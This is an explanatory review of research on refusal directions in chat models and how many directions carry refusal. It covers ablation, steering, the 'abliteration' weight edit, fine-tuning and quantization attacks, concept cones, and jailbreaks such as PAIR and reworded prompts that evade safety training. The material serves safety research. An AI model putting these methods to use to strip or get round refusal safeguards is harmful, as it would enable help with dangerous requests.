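# Does the number of directions behind a safety behaviour predict how well it withstands attack?

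## Refusal, its direction and the four ways to attack it

Refusal is the behaviour in which a chat model declines a request, usually because an answer would help someone do harm. Developers deliberately train models to do this. In 2024, researchers showed that they could switch refusal off in 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) by deleting a single direction from each model's internal activity. Later work found models on which the same method has much less effect. It is unclear whether refusal withstands attack better when it is spread over more directions, and if so, against which attacks. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

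### What happens inside the model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It turns every token of the input into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often around thirty. In the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

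new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward update depends only on the token's own vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and starts again.

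An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. There are 2,048 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that Labunets (2026) analysed in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. A direction is an arrow of length one in the activation space. Because all layers share one residual stream, an early layer can pass information to a later one by pushing the activation in a particular direction. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, documents layers writing into small subspaces that later layers read. A behaviour "has" a direction if adding or removing that direction changes the behaviour. Establishing this requires an experiment, because the geometry alone isn't enough.

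After its first round of training, on huge amounts of text, a model only continues text, so it may well answer a dangerous question. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further on example conversations, including harmful prompts paired with refusals. This training makes the opening words of a refusal, which tend to be alike ("I'm sorry"), more probable after a harmful prompt. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier findings that refusal is concentrated mostly in the first few tokens of the reply, so forcing a compliant opening bypasses it. The activation just before the reply begins is therefore a sensible place to look for the decision to refuse.

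### The 2024 experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there. They took 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each, and recorded the activations at every layer, at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

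r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)  and  r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Here μ is the average activation of a group, ‖r‖ is the length of r, and r̂ is r scaled to length one. This difference in means gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and the researchers chose among the candidates by testing them on further prompts. A candidate had to reduce refusal of harmful requests when they removed it and cause refusal of harmless ones when they added it. Removing it also had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.

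Removing the direction, or ablation, means subtracting from an activation h whatever part of it lies along r̂. Adding it, or steering, means pushing h by a chosen amount α:

ablation: h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

steering: h′ = h + α r̂

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (5, 6) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The difference in means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The product r̂·h measures how far an activation h lies along this direction. It is 7.8 and 5.0 for the harmful prompts, and 1.2 and 1.6 for the harmless ones. A new harmful prompt with h = (5, 5) has a component along r̂ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which removes the component along r̂ and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged.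 Steering adds 5r̂ = (3, 4) to the harmless activation (2, 0). The result is (5, 4), whose component of 6.2 falls in the range of the harmful prompts. If later layers decide whether to refuse based only on this component, the model now answers the new harmful prompt and refuses the harmless one.

Roughly this happened in the real models. With the direction ablated at every layer and every token, Llama-3 8B went from refusing 95% of harmful requests to refusing 1%. With the direction added, models refused harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make the removal permanent by editing each weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

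W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

After this edit, no layer can write anything along r̂, so the edit has the same effect as ablating r̂ while the model runs. People who publish such models call the edit abliteration.

The edited models scored close to the originals on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, but their scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics on which a chat model would decline or hedge. The researchers did not assume that the result would hold for untested or proprietary models, and they treated their way of picking the direction as a workable heuristic.

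Two years later, the finding seems to describe only some models well. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies a similar weight edit to newer models. On harmful requests that weren't used to estimate the direction, the refusal rate fell from 0.575 to 0 in OLMo-3-7B and from 1.0 to 0 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.90 to 0.475 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of Llama's resistance may come from the edit being weaker, since it changed only one layer and the 2024 version changed all of them. The edit also did more damage to Llama. Its accuracy on a 48-item test of moral judgement dropped from 0.75 to about 0.60, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 0.75. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, removing the direction estimated at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent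 compliance.

Findings also differ on where the direction comes from. Arditi and colleagues found that it already separates harmful from harmless prompts in base models, which have had no safety training, and took this as a sign that safety training builds on something already present. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-3 and compared it with the one in the finished model. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.155, about twice what a matched random comparison would give but still very low. Both findings can be true. Harmful prompts may lie a little further along some direction in the base model even if that direction isn't the main difference between them and harmless prompts, and training may then make refusal depend on it.

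### Four kinds of attack

Ablation deletes the component of the activations along one or more directions. It requires no training. An attacker needs the weights, or at least control over the computer that runs the model, plus a few hundred prompts to estimate the direction. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, and Labunets notes that insiders and thieves could have the same access to a closed one.

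Steering adds a multiple, α, of a direction to the activations while the model runs, and it needs the same control over them. A negative α pushes the model towards compliance and a positive one towards refusal. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero whatever it was before, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so in the toy example α = −5 would leave the harmful prompt with a component of 2. Both formulas are still in common use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, applies them to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to check that an estimated direction has the expected effect.

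A fine-tuning attack weakens a model's refusals by training it further, which changes some or all of its weights. The attacker needs access to the weights or to a developer's service for customising models, but does not have to know any direction, because the training process determines which changes lower refusal. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) documents weaker refusals across 138 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on harmless data. The activations at the request still showed that it was harmful, so fine-tuning had apparently broken the link between recognising harm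 and declining.

Quantization stores the numbers in a model with fewer bits. At 4 bits each weight takes one of sixteen values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size and leaves a rounding error in nearly every weight. People usually do this to fit a model on a laptop, although Kaya cites work in which attackers prepared a model so that it misbehaves only after rounding. Quantization can weaken or strengthen refusal. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding made one 3-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests more often when given the first words of a compliant answer, but made another comply with fewer jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get round refusal). Some systems also round the activations that the model keeps in memory while it writes. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), rounding these to 4 bits hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate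 (65.3% to 65.0%), but the rate rose to 76.6% at 3 bits and fell to 34.7% at 2 bits.

### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the attacked model complies. An easy way to detect compliance is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count a success if none appears. Gibberish then counts as a success, which is a serious problem for attacks that work by damaging activations. Reblitz-Richardson encountered this problem with GPT-OSS-20B, where a direction averaged over the model's written reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Keyword matching would have made this one of the more vulnerable models in the study.

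Keyword matching can count far more successful attacks than a judge model does, even when the attacked model stays fluent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight prompt-based attacks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One attack translated requests into rarely used languages. By keyword matching, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), but a language model that judged whether the replies were specific and convincing found only 4 successes (2.7%). Of the 50 replies the researchers examined from one model, 31 were translations of the request back into English.

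Repeated attempts also inflate the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and one success in K attempts is enough, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 independent tries. Some of the requests labelled "harmful" in common test sets are also not harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of a question about how adult websites run their subscriptions.

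Better judges help, but they still miss some harmful replies. In one of Kaya's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the automatic judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, while human labelling found it in 38.3%. The gap seems to be mostly due to replies that broke off just as they began to comply. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and differences of a few percentage points between them mean very little.

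The attack success rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Kaya therefore tested safe prompts too, and found that the model that had become more resistant to jailbreaks after rounding also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Refusal and over-refusal often rise and fall together under steering as well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

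### Two opposite expectations

Spreading refusal across several directions might protect it. Under the ablation formula, ablating one direction zeroes only one component, so the others remain and the model can still refuse. Labunets expects this protection in models whose refusal has a higher stable rank, a count of directions weighted by their strength. GPT-OSS-20B is consistent with this, but it differs from the other models in so many ways that it is weak evidence.

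But one can argue about as easily that more directions make a behaviour easier to attack. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work on concept cones, infinite families of directions each of which can control refusal. If an attacker can use any of them to control the behaviour, more directions mean more ways to attack it. Fine-tuning and rounding do not target a single direction, and a behaviour that takes up more of the space gives them more to disrupt.

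How well refusal withstands attack depends heavily on how the later layers combine the directions. Suppose a disturbance removes each direction with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If one surviving direction is enough for a refusal, a model with five directions fails to refuse with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the model needs all five, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a model with only one direction. The second five-direction model is therefore about 41,000 times as likely to fail as the first. Real disturbances are not independent, and real models probably lie somewhere between these extremes.

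## Ways to count the dimensions of a behaviour

The calculation above assumed that refusal had five directions. In a real model, researchers have to count the directions, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same activations. Most of these methods start from a matrix M. To build it, researchers record the activation for each of n harmful prompts at a chosen layer and token position, then subtract the average activation on harmless prompts. Each result is a row of M, with one column for each number in the activation. Labunets uses this matrix to study OLMo-2. The rows of M average to r, the difference in means, but they also contain the variation from prompt to prompt, which r leaves out.

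### Counting with singular values

Singular value decomposition splits M into perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. The first is the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared component, and σ₁² is that total. The second is the strongest direction perpendicular to the first, with total σ₂², and so on. The sum σ₁² + σ₂² + … is the total squared length of the rows. The ordinary rank of M is the number of nonzero singular values σ. It is of little use here because the slightest noise makes nearly all of them positive.

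One remedy is to set a threshold τ, such as 90%, and find the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ τ

The share-of-variance count is the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share, τ, of the variance. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to the change that extra safety training made in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, subtracted the identity map (which leaves every activation unchanged), and counted the singular directions of the difference. When they trained the model on example refusals, the count was 1 throughout the first ten layers at every τ they tried, peaked around layer 20, and fell back to 1 at the last layer. When they trained it on pairs of better and worse replies instead, the count kept rising to the last layer. The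 method's weakness is that the count in the later layers depends on the choice of τ.

Stable rank needs no threshold:

sr(M) = ‖M‖F² / ‖M‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here ‖M‖F² is the total squared length of the rows, and ‖M‖₂² is the part of it that lies along the strongest direction. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that the stable rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It can be far below the ordinary rank. For example, if each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however many directions there are. Other authors call the stable rank "effective rank", but Pan and colleagues use that name for the share-of-variance count, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which quantity a paper reports.

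Stable rank is sensitive to outliers. Suppose five prompts each shift the activation by 1 along a separate axis, and a sixth shifts it by 10 along a sixth axis. The stable rank is 105/100 = 1.05. Without the sixth prompt, it is 5. Ipsen and Saibaba use a matrix of this kind to prove that deleting a row or column can raise the stable rank, though it can never raise the ordinary rank. Ablation can also raise the stable rank, by deleting a direction that outweighed all the others.

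The participation ratio is the usual measure in neuroscience. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along its main directions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio (PR) is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the strongest directions, equal in number to the PR, typically accounted for 70 to 80% of the variance. On the same matrix, the PR is never below the stable rank, because λ₁² + λ₂² + … is at most λ₁(λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

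The three measures can give quite different counts. Suppose the data have an average of zero and variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 along five directions. The share-of-variance count is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 5 at 90%. The stable rank is 8/4 = 2, and the participation ratio is 64/20 = 3.2. All three measures use only recorded activations and don't test what the model does.

### How much one direction can take away

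Stable rank matters for ablation because of a short proof. Let u be any direction and let m be a row of M, the shift for one prompt. Ablating u removes the component along u from the harmful activation and from the harmless average alike, so the row becomes m − (m·u)u and its squared length falls by (m·u)². Over all the rows, the loss is the sum of these terms, which is ‖Mu‖². By definition no direction gives a larger sum than the strongest one, so ‖Mu‖² ≤ ‖M‖₂². Dividing by the total squared length gives

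share removed = ‖Mu‖² / ‖M‖F² ≤ ‖M‖₂² / ‖M‖F² = 1 / sr(M)

Removing one direction therefore reduces the total squared length of the rows by at most two thirds when the stable rank is 1.5, and by at most one third when the stable rank is 3. By the same argument, removing k directions reduces it by at most a fraction k/sr(M).

An example with five axes shows what raises the stable rank. In model A, every harmful prompt shifts the activation by (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). In model B, each harmful prompt shifts the activation by 10 along one of the five axes, with a fifth of the prompts on each axis. The average shift in model B is also (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), so an attacker who computes the difference in means gets the same direction from both models.

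In model A all the rows are identical, so the stable rank is 1 and removing the mean direction removes everything. In model B the total squared length is the same along each of the five axes, so the stable rank is 5. The mean direction is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5, and each prompt has a component of 10/√5 ≈ 4.47 along it. The square of that component is 20, out of a squared length of 100, so removing the mean direction removes 20%, the maximum that the bound allows.

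Refusal involves five axes in both models. Model B has a higher stable rank because different prompts use different axes. A developer would gain nothing by training a model to write its refusal signal to a hundred axes in the same pattern for every prompt, because that pattern is still one direction.

The bound applies to a single layer, whereas the usual attack ablates at every layer. The layers then compute different updates, which can do further damage. The bound also concerns squared length rather than refusal. The rows of M contain every difference between a harmful prompt and the average harmless one, including topic and wording. Variation in these raises the stable rank without giving the model another way to refuse. The bound also doesn't determine how much of the shift a model can lose before it stops refusing. Model B might stop after losing 20%, or it might still refuse after losing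 most of it.

### Curved sets of points

All the counts so far assume flat geometry. Points along a curve need only one coordinate, the distance along the curve, but the curve may span many dimensions. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) lie on a closed curve, but if t is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, their stable rank and participation ratio are both 4.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally, in this case 1. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to estimate it from each point's two nearest neighbours. For every point, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the points are evenly spread at that scale in d dimensions, the probability that this ratio exceeds some value μ is μ⁻ᵈ. The second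 neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points in one dimension, a quarter in two, and about one in a thousand in ten. The method sorts the ratios and estimates d by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. On 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space, Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01.

Noise is a serious problem for this method. Facco and colleagues took points from a flat plane and added very slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it climbed as they added more points, because the neighbours were so close together that noise made up much of the distance between them. They recommend repeating the estimate at several sample sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues,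 2021) introduces successors that use more distant neighbours and are less sensitive to noise.

An intrinsic dimension also doesn't identify any directions, so an attacker or defender cannot act on it directly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found it to be a poor predictor of how well steering works. Mathematicians also use "intrinsic dimension" for an unrelated property of matrices that is closely related to stable rank.

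### Layer, token position, centring and sample size

Two studies that use the same formula on the same model can get different counts if they measure different layers. Chun and colleagues measured the participation ratio of sentences in nine languages in a Llama 3 base model, and it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Even a layer that loses no information can change the count. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum, because it stretches some directions more than others. Labunets proves that the stable rank changes by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. Labunets also warns that a layer may have a high stable rank even though its refusal direction hardly affects the model's behaviour. Comparisons of stable rank therefore make sense at one fixed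 layer, or at layers where ablation is known to work.

The token position where activations are recorded also matters. Labunets records them where the model is about to choose the first token of its reply, Pan and colleagues record them at the first token the model has generated, and Chun and colleagues record them at the last token of a sentence. Prompts on very different topics may well produce similar activations just before a reply if the model is about to open every reply with the same words.

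Centring means subtracting the average row from every row before counting. The participation ratio normally includes this step, but the stable rank in Labunets' work does not. In model B of the five-axis example, centring lowers the stable rank from 5 to 4, because it deletes the mean direction. In model A it leaves nothing to count. Centring can also raise the stable rank. Suppose every prompt shifts the activation by 10 along a common axis, and by 2 up or down along one of five others. The stable rank is 104/100 = 1.04 before centring and 5 after. An attacker who removes the common axis removes 96% of the squared length, so the uncentred stable rank is the relevant measure for ablation. Pan and colleagues' count is closer to a centred one, because it leaves out the constant term in their fitted map, which captures any shift that all prompts share.

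Small samples usually make the count too low. A matrix with 60 rows cannot have a rank above 60, and the participation ratio falls short long before it reaches that ceiling. For P inputs and Q recorded neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1 / PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / PR(true)

The term 1/Q corrects for unrecorded neurons, so it drops out for a language model, where every neuron can be recorded. A true value of 50 is then measured as about 33 with 100 prompts and about 48 with 1,000. Chun and colleagues also give a corrected estimator, which averages only over combinations of distinct inputs and recovers the true value on artificial data. The bias matters much less when the true value is small. Labunets' stable ranks for refusal, measured with 60 prompts, were only about 1 to 3.

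### Counting by experiment

The removal rank of a behaviour is the smallest number of directions whose removal ends it. If the columns of a matrix U are k directions at right angles to one another, removing all of them means

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

To find the removal rank, a researcher runs the model with the directions removed and judges its replies. The researcher has to decide what refusal rate counts as the end of refusal, and how much damage to harmless replies is acceptable, since removing every direction would end any behaviour. A successful attack with k directions proves that the removal rank is at most k, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the rank is higher, because a better choice of directions might have worked. Refusal in Llama-3 8B has a removal rank of 1, at least on the prompts of the 2024 experiment.

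Removal rank can be much lower than the number of directions that affect a behaviour. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for concept cones by gradient descent. A cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another. The researchers optimised the cone so that adding any direction in it makes the model refuse more, while ablating that direction makes the model answer harmful requests. If they succeed completely, the cone has N dimensions but the removal rank is 1, because ablating any one of its directions is enough. A large cone is therefore no evidence that the directions back each other up. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles are not always independent, since ablating one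 can change the component along another in later layers.

A direction can also rank near the top and have almost no effect when a model is steered along it. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) extracted several refusal directions from Qwen3-8B, ranked them by how sensitive a trained predictor was to each, and steered the model along the top five on harmless sentences. The first caused refusals. The second caused some, but soon turned the output into nonsense. The third and fourth made no meaningful difference, and the fifth never caused a refusal. Ablation had given different results, and the researchers could not tell whether a bug in their code explained the mismatch. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites several such findings and concludes that representing refusal in multiple dimensions does not show that an attacker has to remove several directions.

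### The rank of a weight change

Fine-tuning changes weights, so one can also count the dimensions of the change, ΔW = W(after) − W(before), for each weight matrix. This requires both versions of the model but no prompts. In the simplest case, abliteration, ΔW = −r̂ r̂ᵀW, which has rank 1 because everything it adds to the output lies along r̂. But the rank of ΔW does not determine how many directions of the activations change. Small changes in many matrices can add up, and a strong direction in ΔW has no effect if no real input activates it.

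The count often depends on a threshold here too. *LSSF* (2026), a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, splits a "safety vector" in the weights into singular components and uses an entropy threshold to set how many it keeps.

The stable rank of a weight matrix W also sets a minimum on the relative error that random noise causes in its output. Take an input x of length one and add independent noise with variance 1 to each coordinate. The expected squared error in the output Wx is ‖W‖F². The squared length of Wx is at most ‖W‖₂², so the squared error relative to the signal is at least ‖W‖F²/‖W‖₂² = sr(W). A high stable rank therefore limits the damage from removing one direction but raises the minimum relative error from random noise. This gives some mathematical support both to the expectation that spreading refusal over more directions makes it more robust and to the opposite expectation.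 However, the noise result counts errors in every output direction, and refusal may depend on only a few of them.

### Robust image classifiers and low dimension

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) seems at first to show that low dimension protects an image classifier. It studies adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. For each class, such as "cat", it defines the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough.

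The images in the main experiment have 3,072 pixel values. Real photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10 and a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of about 20. For a standard network that strong attacks fool every time, the perceptual manifold had a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of at least 500. Across 18 networks, those that withstood attack better had lower-dimensional manifolds, but even the most robust ones had a participation ratio of about 250 and a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of about 150. The trend was the same on larger images, with 150,528 pixel values, where a standard network's manifold had a participation ratio above 130,000.

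The proposed explanation is that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so a small change can move any image into it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, Salvatore and colleagues found that the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from low to full.

The evidence is a correlation, and the sampling method may explain part of it. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make a fragile network classify it as a cat with high confidence, so the samples remain almost pure noise. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 measured for the standard network's samples. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how much each image had to change, which is a measure of robustness.

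Even if the explanation is right, it is not evidence against spreading a behaviour over more directions inside a model. The study measures the dimension of a set of inputs, whereas stable rank and removal rank describe activations, and one kind of measure can rise while the other falls. For example, a detector that responds whenever one weighted sum of the pixels exceeds a threshold uses a single internal direction, yet the images that trigger it can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. If the detector also requires 1,000 other weighted sums to stay close to zero, it uses 1,001 internal directions, and the images that trigger it can vary freely in only about 2,072 dimensions.

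## How many directions refusal has, and whether they back each other up

Researchers using different methods have counted from one to at least five refusal directions. Much of the disagreement arises because "multi-dimensional" can refer to three properties. Refusal is spread if more than one direction carries it. A direction is sufficient if adding it alone makes the model refuse. Refusal is redundant if it survives the removal of some of the directions that carry it. An attacker who removes directions has to overcome redundancy, but a model can have the other two properties without it.

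### A threshold example

Suppose refusal depends on five directions at right angles, and a harmful prompt shifts the activation by 2 along each. Later layers add up the five components, which gives 10, and the model refuses if the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 9, removing one direction leaves 8 and the model complies. If the threshold is 3, the model still refuses after three directions are removed, because the total is 4, and complies only after a fourth is removed. Refusal is spread equally across the five directions in both cases, but it is redundant only when the threshold is low.

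Steering doesn't distinguish the two models. If a harmless prompt has a total of zero, a researcher can add 9 along a single direction as easily as 3, so every direction is enough on its own to cause refusal in both models. The test would be informative about redundancy only if the model still refused when the researcher added no more than 2, the ordinary contribution.

The same example shows how a single mechanism can look five-dimensional. Removing a unit vector u = (u₁, …, u₅) lowers the total by

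2(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅)²

If none of the coordinates is negative, the loss is at least 2 (when u is one of the five axes) and at most 10 (when u is their average). With a threshold of 9, removing any such direction ends refusal, so the model has a five-dimensional concept cone, even though every prompt causes the same shift and the later layers compute only one number. With a threshold of 3, the loss has to exceed 7, so refusal ends only when the removed direction is near the middle of the cone. If ablating any direction in a cone ends refusal, that suggests a high threshold and therefore little redundancy.

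### Cones found by gradient search

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones in seven chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first developed a search for a single direction, which starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent. Two penalties push the vector towards the effects on refusal that every direction in a cone must have, and a third penalises any change that ablating it makes to replies to harmless prompts. On Llama-3 8B, ablating the resulting direction worked about as well as an attack as ablating the difference in means (80.3% against 79.7% success). Across the models, directions found this way lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference in means did.

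To find a cone, the researchers adjusted several vectors together, making them perpendicular again after each step. They applied the penalties to the vectors themselves and to random combinations of them with no negative weights. Then they drew 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, but the least effective directions became much weaker as the dimension grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, they weakened sharply at five dimensions. The vectors at the edges of a cone tended to fail first, as the threshold example would lead one to expect, since an edge direction there removes 2 from the total and the central one removes all 10.

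A cone could therefore be little more than the neighbourhood of one direction, but two results from Wollschläger and colleagues suggest otherwise. In the first, they sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept whichever worked best on each prompt. With few tries, this worked better than repeatedly using a single direction with some randomness in the replies. Different directions apparently suit different prompts, though with many tries the randomness mattered more.

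The other result concerns independence, which right angles alone don't guarantee. Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions λ and μ representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, μ) = cos(x after ablating λ, μ)  and  cos(x, λ) = cos(x after ablating μ, λ)

where x is the activation. They added a penalty for breaking this condition and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Ablating any of them led to more compliance than ablating a random direction, though each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better with every direction added, and with four or more it beat the difference in means.

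This is good evidence that refusal is spread across several directions. In the threshold example, removing a direction perpendicular to the average shift changes nothing, because its coordinates sum to zero, so the real models must be using something that the difference in means leaves out. But the result doesn't show redundancy. If the directions were full backups for each other, removing just one would have no effect. The steady increase looks more like a sum in which the prompts that clear the threshold by the least fail first. An attacker also gains little from the extra directions, since it took about four of them to beat the ordinary one.

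All these searches used the same target replies, which the researchers had produced by ablating or adding the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the searches from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

Pan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on a range of jailbreaks, and the average harmfulness score of its replies fell from 0.65 to 0.05. They then removed individual singular directions of the change that the training produced. After they removed the strongest one at layer 25, the fine-tuned model could no longer refuse at all.

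The smaller directions had narrower roles. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against refusal. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and promoted refusal. Removing the sixth-strongest direction at that layer stopped the model refusing jailbreaks made by PAIR, a method that often wraps a request in an imaginary scenario and asks the model to begin its answer agreeably. The model still refused the other kinds of jailbreak.

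In this model, smaller directions detect particular kinds of prompt and feed into one large direction that controls refusal. None of the smaller directions can replace the large one. Losing the large direction ends all refusal, and losing a small one creates a vulnerability to one kind of attack, so the extra directions add points of failure. Suppressing most of the smaller directions also reduced refusal, even with the largest left in place.

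Pan and colleagues then used a second language model to reword jailbreaks without the words that contributed most to the dominant direction. After the target model had trained on 80 examples of each attack, the reworded prompts still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with at most 12% for the other attacks listed. The model had apparently learned to recognise the usual wording of jailbreaks more than the harm in them.

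The method can only find directions that the extra training changed, so it misses those that refusal already relied on before that training. The paper's appendix also describes the training targets as the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A model that learns to choose between two labels may well develop one dominant direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that are not dangerous, for example because the request is incomplete or treats the model as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimates a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crime, but −0.06 between those for incomplete requests and harmless requests that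 sound dangerous. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because repeated estimates for the same kind of refusal, each from 64 prompts, usually had a cosine of 0.95 or more.

These differences hardly affect the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal under steering, though some directions need stronger steering than others. The main comparison is not very informative, because it uses steering so strong that Gemma refused almost everything, but the results at lower strengths are more convincing. At a strength of 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma refuse all harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for help with crime gave almost the same result, 98% and 66%, at a strength of 30.

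The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. In a test with 25 harmful prompts per direction, steering Gemma along the "human" direction always produced replies that mentioned the model's own limitations, such as having no body. Steering it along the direction for incomplete requests usually produced replies saying that the request was unclear.

Ablation separated the kinds of request more clearly. After the researchers ablated one safety direction in Gemma, it refused at most 15% of the requests in each safety-related category, but 34% to 45% in each of the four categories unrelated to safety. Different directions handle different kinds of request here, like the prompts on separate axes in model B. This doesn't help against an attacker, because a direction that makes the model decline to transcribe an audio file it cannot hear can't back up one that makes it decline to help with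 a crime.

In a further ablation test, removing any one of the 11 directions ended at most 14% of refusals on a common set of prompts that Gemma had refused. This probably reflects poor estimates of the directions more than surviving backups. Removing the best direction from a broader selection of prompts ended 81% of refusals. Removing each of two directions from the WildGuardMix data set, which differed in how the researchers had picked the prompts, ended 2% and 76%.

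### Many layers and many parts of the network

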